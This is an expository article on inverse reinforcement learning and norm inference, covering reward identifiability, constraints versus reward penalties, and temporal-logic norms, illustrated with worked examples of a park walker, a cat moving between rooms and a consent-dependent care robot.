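# Inferring an agent's norms by inverse reinforcement learning: conflicting rewards and actions never taken

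## How rewards and norms are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and the agent finds behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Two years later, he and Andrew Ng gave three procedures for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills from examples and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Arora and Doshi (2018) describe both kinds of application in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a controller, and researchers predicted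 the routes of taxis.

In 2016, Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark proposed a more ambitious use of IRL, as a route to value alignment, which means making AI systems act as people want them to. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argued in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017) that IRL could not achieve this alone, because norms and reasons matter to ethical conduct and observed behaviour is a poor guide to either.

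### A walk across a park

A woman enters a park by the south gate and wants to leave by the north gate. The path around the lawn takes four moves, and walking straight across the grass takes three. She always takes the path, and an observer wants to know why.

A Markov decision process is the usual model of such a situation. It has states (the two gates, three points along the path, two stretches of grass) and actions (at the south gate she picks the path or the grass; after that she just walks on). Transition probabilities give the chance of ending up in each state after each action, and on dry ground every move succeeds. A reward function assigns a number to each step, say 10 for reaching the north gate and 0 for everything else. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1 and here set to 0.9, multiplies a reward once for every move of delay. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only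 on the present state and action.

Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy π from a starting state is the discounted reward she can expect by following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

where s is the starting state, r₁ is the reward on the first move, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on, and 𝔼 stands for the average over whatever chance may bring.

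The path gives her the reward of 10 on the fourth move, so it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Crossing the grass gives it to her on the third move, so it is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.10. Under this reward function she should cross the grass, but she doesn't, so either the reward function is wrong or something else is keeping her off. If each stretch of grass gives her a reward of −1, crossing is worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.10 = 6.20, which is less than the path's 7.29.

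### The inverse problem

The observer is given the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, along with either the demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded walks, and must find the reward function that best explains that policy or those walks. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the problem in essentially this way and adds that it is ill-posed, since several reward functions can have the same optimal policy. In the park, for example, any penalty above about 0.43 per stretch of grass yields the same walk.

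"Best explains" needs some account of how rewards turn into choices. Exact maximisation is a brittle one: a single stray step onto the lawn would refute every reward function on which the path is strictly better. Many IRL methods therefore assume noisily rational choice, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. Arora and Doshi give the version due to Ramachandran and Amir, which after normalising reads

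$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\beta}}$$

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on. With the path at 7.29, the grass at 6.20 and β at 1, she takes the path 75% of the time. At β = 0.25 the figure is 99%, and at β = 5 it is 55%, close to a coin toss. (Arora and Doshi remark that a lower β means more exploratory choices; their own formula implies the opposite.)

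With this rule, an observer can compare candidate reward functions by computing how probable a set of recorded walks would be under each. Brian Ziebart and colleagues built a related probabilistic model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) because their data on how people drive and navigate were noisy and imperfect. The rule adds an unknown, β. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether a person cares a great deal and chooses carelessly or cares less and chooses carefully. Arora and Doshi list β among the settings that researchers still had to supply by hand.

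### Policy, reward and norm

The policy, a table of the action she takes in each place, is the simplest thing to recover. Imitation learning copies it directly, without inferring her rewards, and the copy works as well as the original as long as the park doesn't change.

If the council digs up part of the path, so that the way round takes eight moves, the value of the path falls to 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78. The grass is still worth 6.20, so a walker with this mild distaste for grass cuts across. A copied policy still takes the path, but an observer who has recovered the reward function can redo the calculation and predict the change. Arora and Doshi prefer rewards mainly because even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function carries over. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior*, agree, but warn that an inaccurate estimate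 of the reward is likely to cause problems in the new setting.

A norm is a standard that makes some behaviour required, forbidden or allowed for an agent or a community. It depends more on the setting than on one person's goal. If a woman walking through a park gets a reward of 10 for reaching the north gate, that reward is irrelevant to a man heading for a café on the east side, but "keep off the grass" applies to both of them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that most reward functions can take the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The second half is worth keeping when the task or the person changes.

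Inferring norms from behaviour is risky because people break norms. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a shop. A trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and being caught stealing carries a penalty of 100. Buying the trinket nets 30, while stealing it nets 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, so stealing is more profitable whenever that chance is below about 30% (ignoring a small charge for time spent in the shop). An observer who applies IRL to such agents may recover their reward quite well, and will learn to steal as they do.

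### Kinds of norm, and three ways to represent them

Norms divide into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Arnold and colleagues write simple norms as conditionals, in which an action or state of affairs is obligatory, forbidden or permitted if some condition holds. For example, dog owners must use a lead near the pond, and nobody may step on the lawn except on Sundays, when anybody may. Permissions are the hardest to detect because they show in behaviour only when somebody uses them.

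One way to represent a norm is as a term in the reward, like the penalty of 1 per stretch of grass. This is easy to work with, but it puts the norm on the same scale as everything else she wants, so a large enough reward will make her break the norm. If she has a train to catch and the north gate is therefore worth 30, the path is worth 21.87 and the grass 22.40, so she crosses the grass.

A constraint avoids this by tracking the unwanted behaviour as a separate cost and limiting it. The agent maximises reward, provided that the expected discounted cost stays at or below ε. If each stretch of lawn has a cost of 1 and ε = 0, the agent may not cross the lawn, however much the train is worth. The limit can also be looser. One crossing has a discounted cost of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so ε = 0.19 would allow a crossing on one walk in ten. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*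 (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers the methods for inferring such constraints from demonstrations.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the task reward as known and compares learning a correction to it with learning a separate constraint. The upper bound on the number of samples is larger for the constraint by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at the park's discount factor. But in a new environment, different rewards or transitions can cancel a learned correction, much as the train does, and make behaviour unsafe. Learned constraints transferred better, though the guarantee covers only the critical regions that the old and new environments share.

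The remaining option is to write the norm as a logical formula. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) define a norm as a statement of obligation, permission or prohibition in a deontic logic (a logic of "ought" and "may") and use the reward only to encode the task. Their example is a home-care robot that earns more reward the faster it finishes three jobs: reminding someone to take medication, helping with a shower, and making breakfast. The household expects breakfast after the shower on most days, and medication after breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. They say that designing a single reward to balance these demands is full of pitfalls, whereas a logic with operators for time can state the order directly.

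Some norms cannot be fully captured by a reward defined on states and actions. Arnold and colleagues construct a three-state world in which the right action in one state alternates from visit to visit, depending on what came before. Any reward defined on that world's states and actions has an optimal policy that takes the same action on every visit to that state, which breaks the norm half the time. Adding the relevant history to the states would solve this, but IRL doesn't provide a way to determine which history is relevant.

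Formulas have their own drawbacks. Somebody must supply the vocabulary of propositions. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm looks for the most rewarding policy that satisfies the formula, but it guarantees only a local optimum.

### One walk, several explanations

In the lawn example, different explanations can fit the same walk. The walker may take the path rather than cross the lawn because she dislikes grass, because a ban keeps her off it, or because the path is faster. For the third explanation, suppose that the ground is soggy and half of her attempts to move on from a stretch of grass leave her where she was. Crossing is then worth 6.69 to someone with no distaste for grass and no ban to obey. The path is worth 7.29 under all three explanations, so they lead to different behaviour only when something changes.

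| Why she takes the path | Value of crossing the grass | If the path grows to eight moves | If the ground is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distaste, 1 per stretch | 6.20 | crosses | keeps to the path |
| Ban | 8.10, but out of bounds | keeps to the path | keeps to the path |
| Soggy, slow grass | 6.69 | crosses | crosses |

Soggy ground affects the transition probabilities, which standard IRL takes as given. An observer who wrongly believes the lawn is dry will attribute the walker's detour to a dislike of crossing it. Arora and Doshi list this sensitivity to prior knowledge among the field's main challenges.

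Distaste and a ban are harder to tell apart, because even an observer with a perfect model of the ground can't rule out either. Digging up the path distinguishes them only if the distaste is mild. If the distaste is 2 per stretch, the grass is worth 4.30, less than the lengthened path, so she behaves exactly like someone who obeys a rule. Arnold and colleagues point out more generally that an observer might see the right action in every state and still not know why it was right.

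The other difficulty is that a park has many users, some of whom avoid the lawn while others come to play on it. Suppose that half of all recorded walks cross the grass, and that the observer fits one reward function to all of them. Under the assumption of noisily rational choice, the fitted function values the two routes equally, with a penalty of 0.43 per stretch of grass that just cancels the time saved. That function may not describe anyone in the park. Even an accurate reward function for each visitor would not settle what the rule should be, since no rule gives the gardener an untouched lawn and the children a football pitch.

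### Actions never taken and actions not recorded

Most of the evidence about the lawn comes from what she does not do. In one example, she takes ten walks on dry ground, with β at 1, and never crosses the grass. If she had no distaste for grass and there were no ban, she would take the path on 31% of walks, and the probability of doing so ten times in a row would be about 8 in a million. With a distaste of 1 per stretch, the probability of ten in a row is 5.5%. The ten walks therefore favour this distaste over indifference by roughly 7,000 to one.

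This inference holds only if she could have crossed the lawn and the observer could have seen her do it. If a fence surrounded the lawn, her keeping to the path would be no evidence about her attitude to grass. If the only camera pointed at the path, it would record only walks on the path, whatever her reward function, so ten such recordings would favour neither hypothesis.

From here on, an action never taken means one that was available to the agent but does not occur in the observations. Arora and Doshi treat actions that occurred but went unrecorded as a separate version of the IRL problem, with imperfect perception. In one of their examples, a robot must slip past two patrolling robots while seeing only parts of their rounds. In another, a robot working beside a fruit picker can see the picker's hand but not how hard it squeezes. Methods for such cases restrict the comparison to what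 the observer could see, or treat the missing part as a hidden variable and average over what it might have been.

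## A single agent: which reward functions fit its behaviour

Many reward functions fit the demonstrator's behaviour even when the observer knows its whole policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Which ones fit depends on how the observer thinks the demonstrator chooses actions.

### An agent that always picks the best action

A cat can move between two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay where it is or switch to the other room, and either action always succeeds. Its discount factor is 0.5. The cat always stays when it is in room A and always switches when it is in room B.

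In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make such a policy optimal. Their condition, as Amin and Singh (2016) restate it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers rewards that depend only on the state. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a for the matrix that results if the agent takes action a everywhere. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states:

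$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The inequality must hold in every state. Because the cat never leaves room A, that room is worth R(A) + 0.5R(A) + 0.25R(A) + …, or 2R(A). Room B is worth R(B) + 0.5 × 2R(A) = R(B) + R(A). The condition requires only that room A be worth at least as much as room B, which simplifies to R(A) ≥ R(B). A reward of 1 in A and 0 in B fits, and so does a million in A and −3 in B. The observer can therefore tell which room the cat prefers, but not how strongly it prefers it.

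The case R(A) = R(B) also fits, and it would fit whatever the cat did. If every state has the same reward c, every state has the value c/(1 − γ) under any policy. Since each row of P_π and P_a sums to one, the left-hand side of the condition is then zero, which means that all actions are equally good.

Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the rewards that fit. They preferred the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the rule gives the cat a reward of 1 for room A and 0 for room B. That is a sensible default, but rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 fit the cat's behaviour equally well.

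### An agent that chooses noisily

Noisily rational agents reveal more about their rewards, because their mistakes are informative too. A constant reward would make a noisily rational cat stay and switch equally often, so it is ruled out if the cat does one more often than the other. More generally, Kim and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward identification in inverse reinforcement learning* that constant rewards can't explain all behaviour under this model of choice.

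Suppose, then, that the cat stays with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2, in both rooms. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that produces a given policy of this kind. In their version of the model the agent also gets a bonus, β times the entropy of its choice (a measure of how unpredictable the choice is), so that choosing with some randomness is optimal for it. Rewards may now depend on the action as well as the state. Write f(s,a) for the reward, T(s′|s,a) for the transition probabilities and v(s) for the value of a state, bonus included. The derivation uses the choice rule given earlier, which makes π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, proportional to e^{Q(s,a)/β}, and two further equations:

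$$Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

$$v(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\beta}$$

The equation for v(s) means that the denominator of the choice rule equals e^{v(s)/β}. The choice rule therefore shortens to π(a|s) = e^{(Q(s,a) − v(s))/β}. Taking logarithms gives β log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s), and putting in the definition of Q and rearranging gives

$$f(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

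Every reward that fits the policy must have this form, with v as its value function. More surprisingly, any function v of the state gives a reward f that fits the policy when f is defined by the formula. With this definition, f(s,a) plus the discounted value of the next state equals β log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the equation for the value gives β log Σπ(a|s) + v(s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the value equation for f. Cao and colleagues prove that it is the only solution when the discount factor is below 1, so v is the value function of f and the observed policy is optimal for f.

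The policy therefore fixes the reward only up to an arbitrary function of the state. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. In the cat example, there are four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities, which leaves two unknowns.

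Two choices of v, both with β = 1, show how different the fitting rewards can be. If v is 0 in both rooms, the formula reduces to log π, so in either room staying earns log 0.8 = −0.22 and switching earns log 0.2 = −1.61. We call this the stay-put reward. If v is 4 in room A and 0 in room B, staying in A earns −0.22 + 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.78, and leaving it earns −1.61 + 4 − 0 = 2.39. Staying in B still earns −0.22, while moving from B to A earns −1.61 + 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −3.61. We call this the good-room reward.

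| Action | Stay-put reward | Good-room reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| Leave A for B | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Stay in B | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Leave B for A | −1.61 | −3.61 |

Under the stay-put reward, the rooms are equally good and the cat dislikes moving. Under the good-room reward, A is much better than B, but entering A is unpleasant and leaving it brings an immediate gain. The cat still usually stays in A because of the later reward from being there. Both rewards give the same behaviour once the discounted future is included, which under the good-room reward is worth 2 if the cat ends up in A and 0 if it ends up in B. In A, staying is then worth 1.78 + 2 = 3.78 and leaving is worth 2.39. In B, staying is worth −0.22 and leaving is worth −3.61 + 2 = −1.61. Staying is worth 1.39 more than leaving in both rooms, and e^{1.39} = 4, which gives odds of 80 to 20 in favour of staying.

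Adding a term of the form v(s) − γv(s′) to a reward is known as potential shaping, and Ng and others proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) cite this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* and characterise all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged, for noisily rational agents as well as exactly rational ones.

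### What narrows the reward down

The two explanations of the cat's behaviour differ in how much of it they attribute to future reward, so an observer can tell them apart by changing how much the future matters. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts. Under the stay-put reward, the cat still stays in room A 80% of the time. Under the good-room reward, staying earns 1.78 and leaving earns 2.39, so the cat stays only 35% of the time.

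Changing the environment can also distinguish the two reward functions. Suppose the cat flap sticks, so that half of the cat's attempts to switch rooms fail, and the discount factor is 0.5 again. The stay-put reward still predicts that the cat stays in room A 80% of the time. Solving the equations again for the good-room reward gives 64%.

Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations generally determine the reward up to a constant, which does not affect choices. They apply the formula for f to each observation. Since the reward is the same in both, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action, which gives linear equations in the two unknown value functions. If these equations have a solution that is unique up to constants, that solution gives the reward.

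In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a condition that an observer can check before seeing any behaviour. Two demonstrators share a reward but have their own discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, and their own transition matrices, T¹ and T², for each of the actions a₁ to a_k. With n states, their policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

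$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. It must be 2n − 1, because there are 2n unknown values and no behaviour can settle the constant. For the cat with a working flap and a sticking flap, the rank is 3, as required for two rooms. If only the discount factor differs, the actions must differ enough in where they lead that the differences between their transition matrices, stacked up, have rank n − 1. Rolland and colleagues found that 100 randomly generated pairs of environments, each with 18 states and 5 actions, all passed the rank test, as did a grid of 100 squares in which one demonstrator's moves went astray more often than the other's.

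A single demonstrator in a single environment can be enough if there is a deadline, because the agent has fewer future rewards to consider as the deadline approaches. Suppose the cat makes exactly two moves in each of many runs, always starting in room A, and the observer knows what reward it gets at the end. Its last choice in each run depends only on the immediate reward and that final reward. Any difference between its first choice in room A and its last choice there must come from the difference in value between the rooms. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this, one of which is that the agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of moves.

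Assuming that rewards depend only on the state also helps, and the observer can sometimes test this assumption. No such reward fits the cat that stays 80% of the time in both rooms, because staying in A implies that A is more valuable and staying in B implies the opposite. Such a reward does fit a cat that chooses room A with probability 0.8 from either room. The odds of 4 to 1 mean that half the difference in value is 1.39, so A's reward must exceed B's by 2.77. The observer could learn less from the cat that never made a mistake, only that A's reward was no lower than B's.

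### When the ambiguity stays

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many demonstrators we observe. Suppose the cat enjoys sunshine but can't affect the weather. A bonus of 5 on sunny days then raises the value of every action equally, so it doesn't change the cat's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, the reward can't be identified from any number of demonstrators, even if the variable behaves differently in each of their environments. Such variables are common in economics, where firms respond to demand and investors respond to market swings.

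Rewards that depend only on the state can be ambiguous for another reason. Suppose that everyone who joins the queue in a shop goes to the till next, and nobody reaches the till any other way. Adding c to the reward for queuing and subtracting c/γ from the reward at the till doesn't change behaviour, because the two changes cancel once the second is discounted by one step. Cao and colleagues show that in deterministic environments this kind of link between states is the only obstacle to identifying the reward.

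The form of the reward matters more than the rank condition might suggest. The good-room reward penalises the cat for choosing to leave B. Suppose it penalised arriving in A instead, so that a failed attempt carried a smaller penalty. The two versions are equivalent when the flap works but differ when it sticks. With a sticking flap, the version that penalises arrival predicts 80% staying in both rooms, exactly as the stay-put reward does. This match follows from the result on potential shaping, which holds for any transition probabilities. If the observer allows rewards to depend on where the agent ends up, new environments with the same discount factor never remove the ambiguity. The observer has to vary the discount factor or rule out such rewards in advance.

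In practice, observers usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and a tiny error can turn a matrix that fails the rank test into one that passes. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test with a margin for error. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. All of these results assume one reward throughout, so demonstrators who want different things, or players whose moves affect one another, require other methods.

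### An observer who chooses the environments

Amin and Singh consider an observer who chooses the agent's environments, as a psychologist might choose mazes for a mouse. Here the agent again maximises its reward exactly. They set aside the ambiguity that no experiment could remove, which comes from the constant reward and from changes of scale or zero point. For example, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves in every environment like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they treat the two as the same reward.

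Which reward functions still fit the agent's behaviour depends on the experiment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. This fits a reward at x alone, or a reward at x and a smaller one at a square y on the way. Moving the walls distinguishes these explanations. In the new maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, so y has some reward, and the distances constrain its size.

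An observer who can set any transition probabilities needs few experiments. The observer first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose, in each pair, whether to stay or switch. This eliminates half the candidates for best state, and repeating it leaves one. The same method finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying for good and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds of each gamble, halving the range of possibilities each time, until the agent is close to indifferent. The odds then give that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. With 100 states, it takes seven rounds to find the best, seven to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others to within 1% of the scale.

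Amin and Singh regard such an all-powerful observer as unrealistic. For an observer who can only build walls, they propose choosing at each step the maze that is guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this method does almost as well as the best possible plan, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments. They tried it on mazes of 100 squares, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Without repeated experiments, even with the best combination of maze and selection rule they found, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5.

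### Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. Without that knowledge, the observer can't even tell which options the demonstrator prefers. In the formula for the cat's choices, changing the sign of β and of every reward leaves the probabilities at 80% and 20%. A cat that tends to pick what it likes therefore behaves the same, in every environment, as a cat with opposite tastes that tends to pick what it dislikes.

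Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of a person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy perfectly must still split it into a planner and a reward function. Any reward function fits the observed policy when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that produces that policy whatever the reward, so observation cannot rule out any reward function.

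Several accounts, some of them strange, fit the behaviour of the woman who kept to the path across the park. The natural one is that she wants to reach the north gate, dislikes walking on grass and plans competently. But she may want nothing and take the path automatically. She may look no further than the present step and get a reward of 1 for whichever action she takes. Or she may get −1 for each action she takes and always pick the action with the lowest reward. The natural account can also be reversed, so that she dreads the gate, loves the grass and plans her walks as badly as possible.

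Scientists often face this kind of ambiguity, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually prefer the simpler hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Adding a short instruction, "apply this planner to this reward", to the program for the simplest pair that fits yields the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into one of the strange pairs, such as a planner that always outputs this policy and a reward of zero. The strange pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The reversed account adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the natural one.

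They also conjecture that the natural account is much longer than the strange ones, because a true description of human planning would have to include details such as how far irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person gives different answers when the questions come in a different order. A good description of someone's biases therefore contains information that isn't in their behaviour.

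The word "slightly" in the proof is open to objection, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability. A difference of 10 bits therefore means odds of about 1,000 to one. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the difference be small in a "reasonable" programming language, and they leave what is reasonable to intuition. This objection weakens the case for the automatic walker but barely affects the case for the reversed account, since a program that looks for the minimum is no longer than one that looks for the maximum.

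The argument might also prove too much, because a similar one could be made about physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and one could equally build degenerate splits, such as a law that lists everything that happens. If simplicity can nonetheless find the right laws, it might find the right preferences. How far the comparison holds depends on whether people have anything like a reward function in their heads. If a planner and a reward do generate behaviour, the shortest description of the behaviour may well include them, and the conjecture would be false. If "what she wants" is instead a summary that other people find useful, there is less reason to expect the shortest program to contain it. Even in the favourable case, the true pair would be no simpler than the degenerate ones.

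Even a perfect model of an agent's brain might not be enough to identify its reward function. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether such a model would help, and guessed that it would help only with a further rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann, who don't conclude that the task is hopeless, call these normative assumptions. How few are needed is an open question. Assuming that people do better than chance by their own standards rules out both the reversed account and the automatic walker. It doesn't rule out the woman whose only reward is for doing whatever she does, because she succeeds perfectly. Excluding her takes an assumption about rewards, for example that they depend on places and not on actions.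 Other researchers have assumed a list of particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together, which works to the extent that the list is right.

### Acting well without knowing the reward

An observer may not need the exact reward to find optimal behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for when every reward that fits the observed demonstrators also leads to optimal behaviour there. The condition can hold even when the reward isn't identifiable. In a grid of squares where wind blew the agent about, no number of demonstrators could identify the reward, because the wind didn't depend on the agent's actions. But four demonstrators, each with a different pattern of winds, were enough to train an agent that behaved optimally in other winds. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two demonstrators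 were enough to predict behaviour under much larger shocks to productivity, even though the equations had a rank of 552 and identifying the reward required 799.

If the condition fails, relying on some of the rewards that fit will lead to bad decisions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring how bad. They point out that most methods pick one of the fitting rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Instead, they would have the observer specify what the reward is for, define a loss for getting that wrong, and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

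The example of the cat that always heads for room A shows why it matters what the inferred reward will be used for. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the observer otherwise knows only that R(A) is at least R(B). An observer who has to leave the cat in one room should choose A, since it can't give less reward than B. But if the observer wants to know how much better A is, the behaviour shows only that the difference lies between 0 and 1. An estimate of 0.5 has the smallest worst-case error, 0.5, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward function that fits the behaviour could be wrong by 1.

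Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, answers questions of this last kind, about how much better one policy is than another by the agent's own standards. It finds the lowest and highest answers that any fitting reward allows and returns the midpoint. In their illustration, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three objects on a road, and the observer has six pieces of evidence about those values, from demonstrations and comparisons. By her true values, keeping right is better than keeping left by 0.39. Under the rewards that fit the evidence, this difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returns 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice from the range could be off by as much as 1.64. The guarantee holds but is weak, because the range includes zero and the observer can't be sure which policy Alice prefers.

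The method also needs an assumption about how rational the demonstrator is. For each demonstration, the observer must set an allowance for how far the demonstrator might have fallen short of the best possible result, and the algorithm keeps every reward under which the shortfall is within that allowance. The theoretical guarantee requires the allowance to be above zero. A larger allowance keeps more rewards and widens the range of answers. If it is as large as the greatest total reward anyone could earn, the demonstration rules out no rewards.

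## One agent whose norms conflict: recovering their relative weight

So far the demonstrator has had one reward function, but a person can hold several norms that conflict. For example, someone who is always punctual and never walks on the grass has to break one of these norms if she can only catch her train by crossing a lawn. IRL would fit a single reward function to her behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) that this function may be a compromise between contradictory principles. They write each norm as a separate logical formula and infer how much weight each one has from the demonstrator's behaviour.

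### Norms as formulas about time

The formulas are in linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Gφ means that φ is true now and at every later step, and Fφ means that φ is true now or at some later step. Xφ means that φ is true at the next step, and φ U ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true. For example, the norm "Keep off the grass" is written G ¬onGrass.

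Kasenberg and Scheutz chose this notation partly because it can describe the order of events, which a reward for the present state and action often can't. People can also read a formula and correct it if it is wrong. And a formula applies wherever its propositions do, so G ¬onGrass doesn't have to be revised when the council moves a path.

Linear temporal logic has no operators for "ought" and "may". A formula becomes an obligation by being on the agent's list, and there is no direct way to write a permission. Kasenberg names the missing operators as a limitation in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018), a summary of the project. But in logics that do have such operators, the usual principles imply that everything is obligatory whenever two obligations cannot both be met, as Kasenberg and Scheutz explain in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017).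 Their own approach draws no conclusions from the conflict and looks for the behaviour that breaks the norms least.

### A robot that needs consent

In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018), Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz tested whether IRL can learn a norm that depends on the past. A simulated robot looks after a patient who sometimes wants care and sometimes doesn't. At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot should provide care only if the last signal was consent:

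$$\mathsf{G}\big[(\text{consent} \to (\mathsf{X}\,\text{care} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{withdrawal})) \wedge (\text{withdrawal} \to (\neg\mathsf{X}\,\text{care} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{consent}))\big]$$

Once the patient consents, they receive care at every following step until they withdraw consent, and then receive none until they consent again.

There are six states, defined by the present signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm demonstrated it in 30 runs of 30 steps. A standard IRL program then inferred a reward function from the runs, with each state as a separate feature, and a robot followed the resulting policy for another 30 runs of 30 steps. In every trial, the robot took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of time steps, which is about as good as choosing by coin toss.

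Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to the robot's lack of memory. The right action depends on the last signal, which the state doesn't include, but any reward defined on the states has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

This explanation doesn't quite fit the experiment. The state does include the robot's previous action, and a robot that has obeyed so far can infer the last signal from it. It can follow a signal when there is one and otherwise repeat its last action. This rule uses only the present state, and a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with it would make it optimal. The IRL program couldn't represent such a reward because it assigned rewards to states, not actions. In this simulation, the next state depends only on the robot's present action and a random signal, so if only states are rewarded, the same action is best in every state. A robot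 that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time.

The general argument still holds, because a small change to the experiment would remove the loophole. If the state contained only the signal, a robot without memory would have to guess on the 80% of steps without a signal. It would be wrong about 40% of the time at best, whatever its reward function. Arnold and colleagues' three-state world, in which the right action alternates from visit to visit, doesn't have the loophole either.

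Kasenberg and colleagues accept that IRL could handle this case if the designer added the last signal to the state. They object that neither the agent nor its designer knows in advance which parts of the past a norm will depend on. Knowing that is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Storing the whole history would cover every case, but the agent would then never be in the same state twice, so it couldn't apply what it learned on one occasion to another. The agent therefore needs a mechanism that works out what to remember while it learns. Kasenberg and colleagues say that inferring a formula does this, and they allow that a recurrent neural network might do it too, though less transparently.

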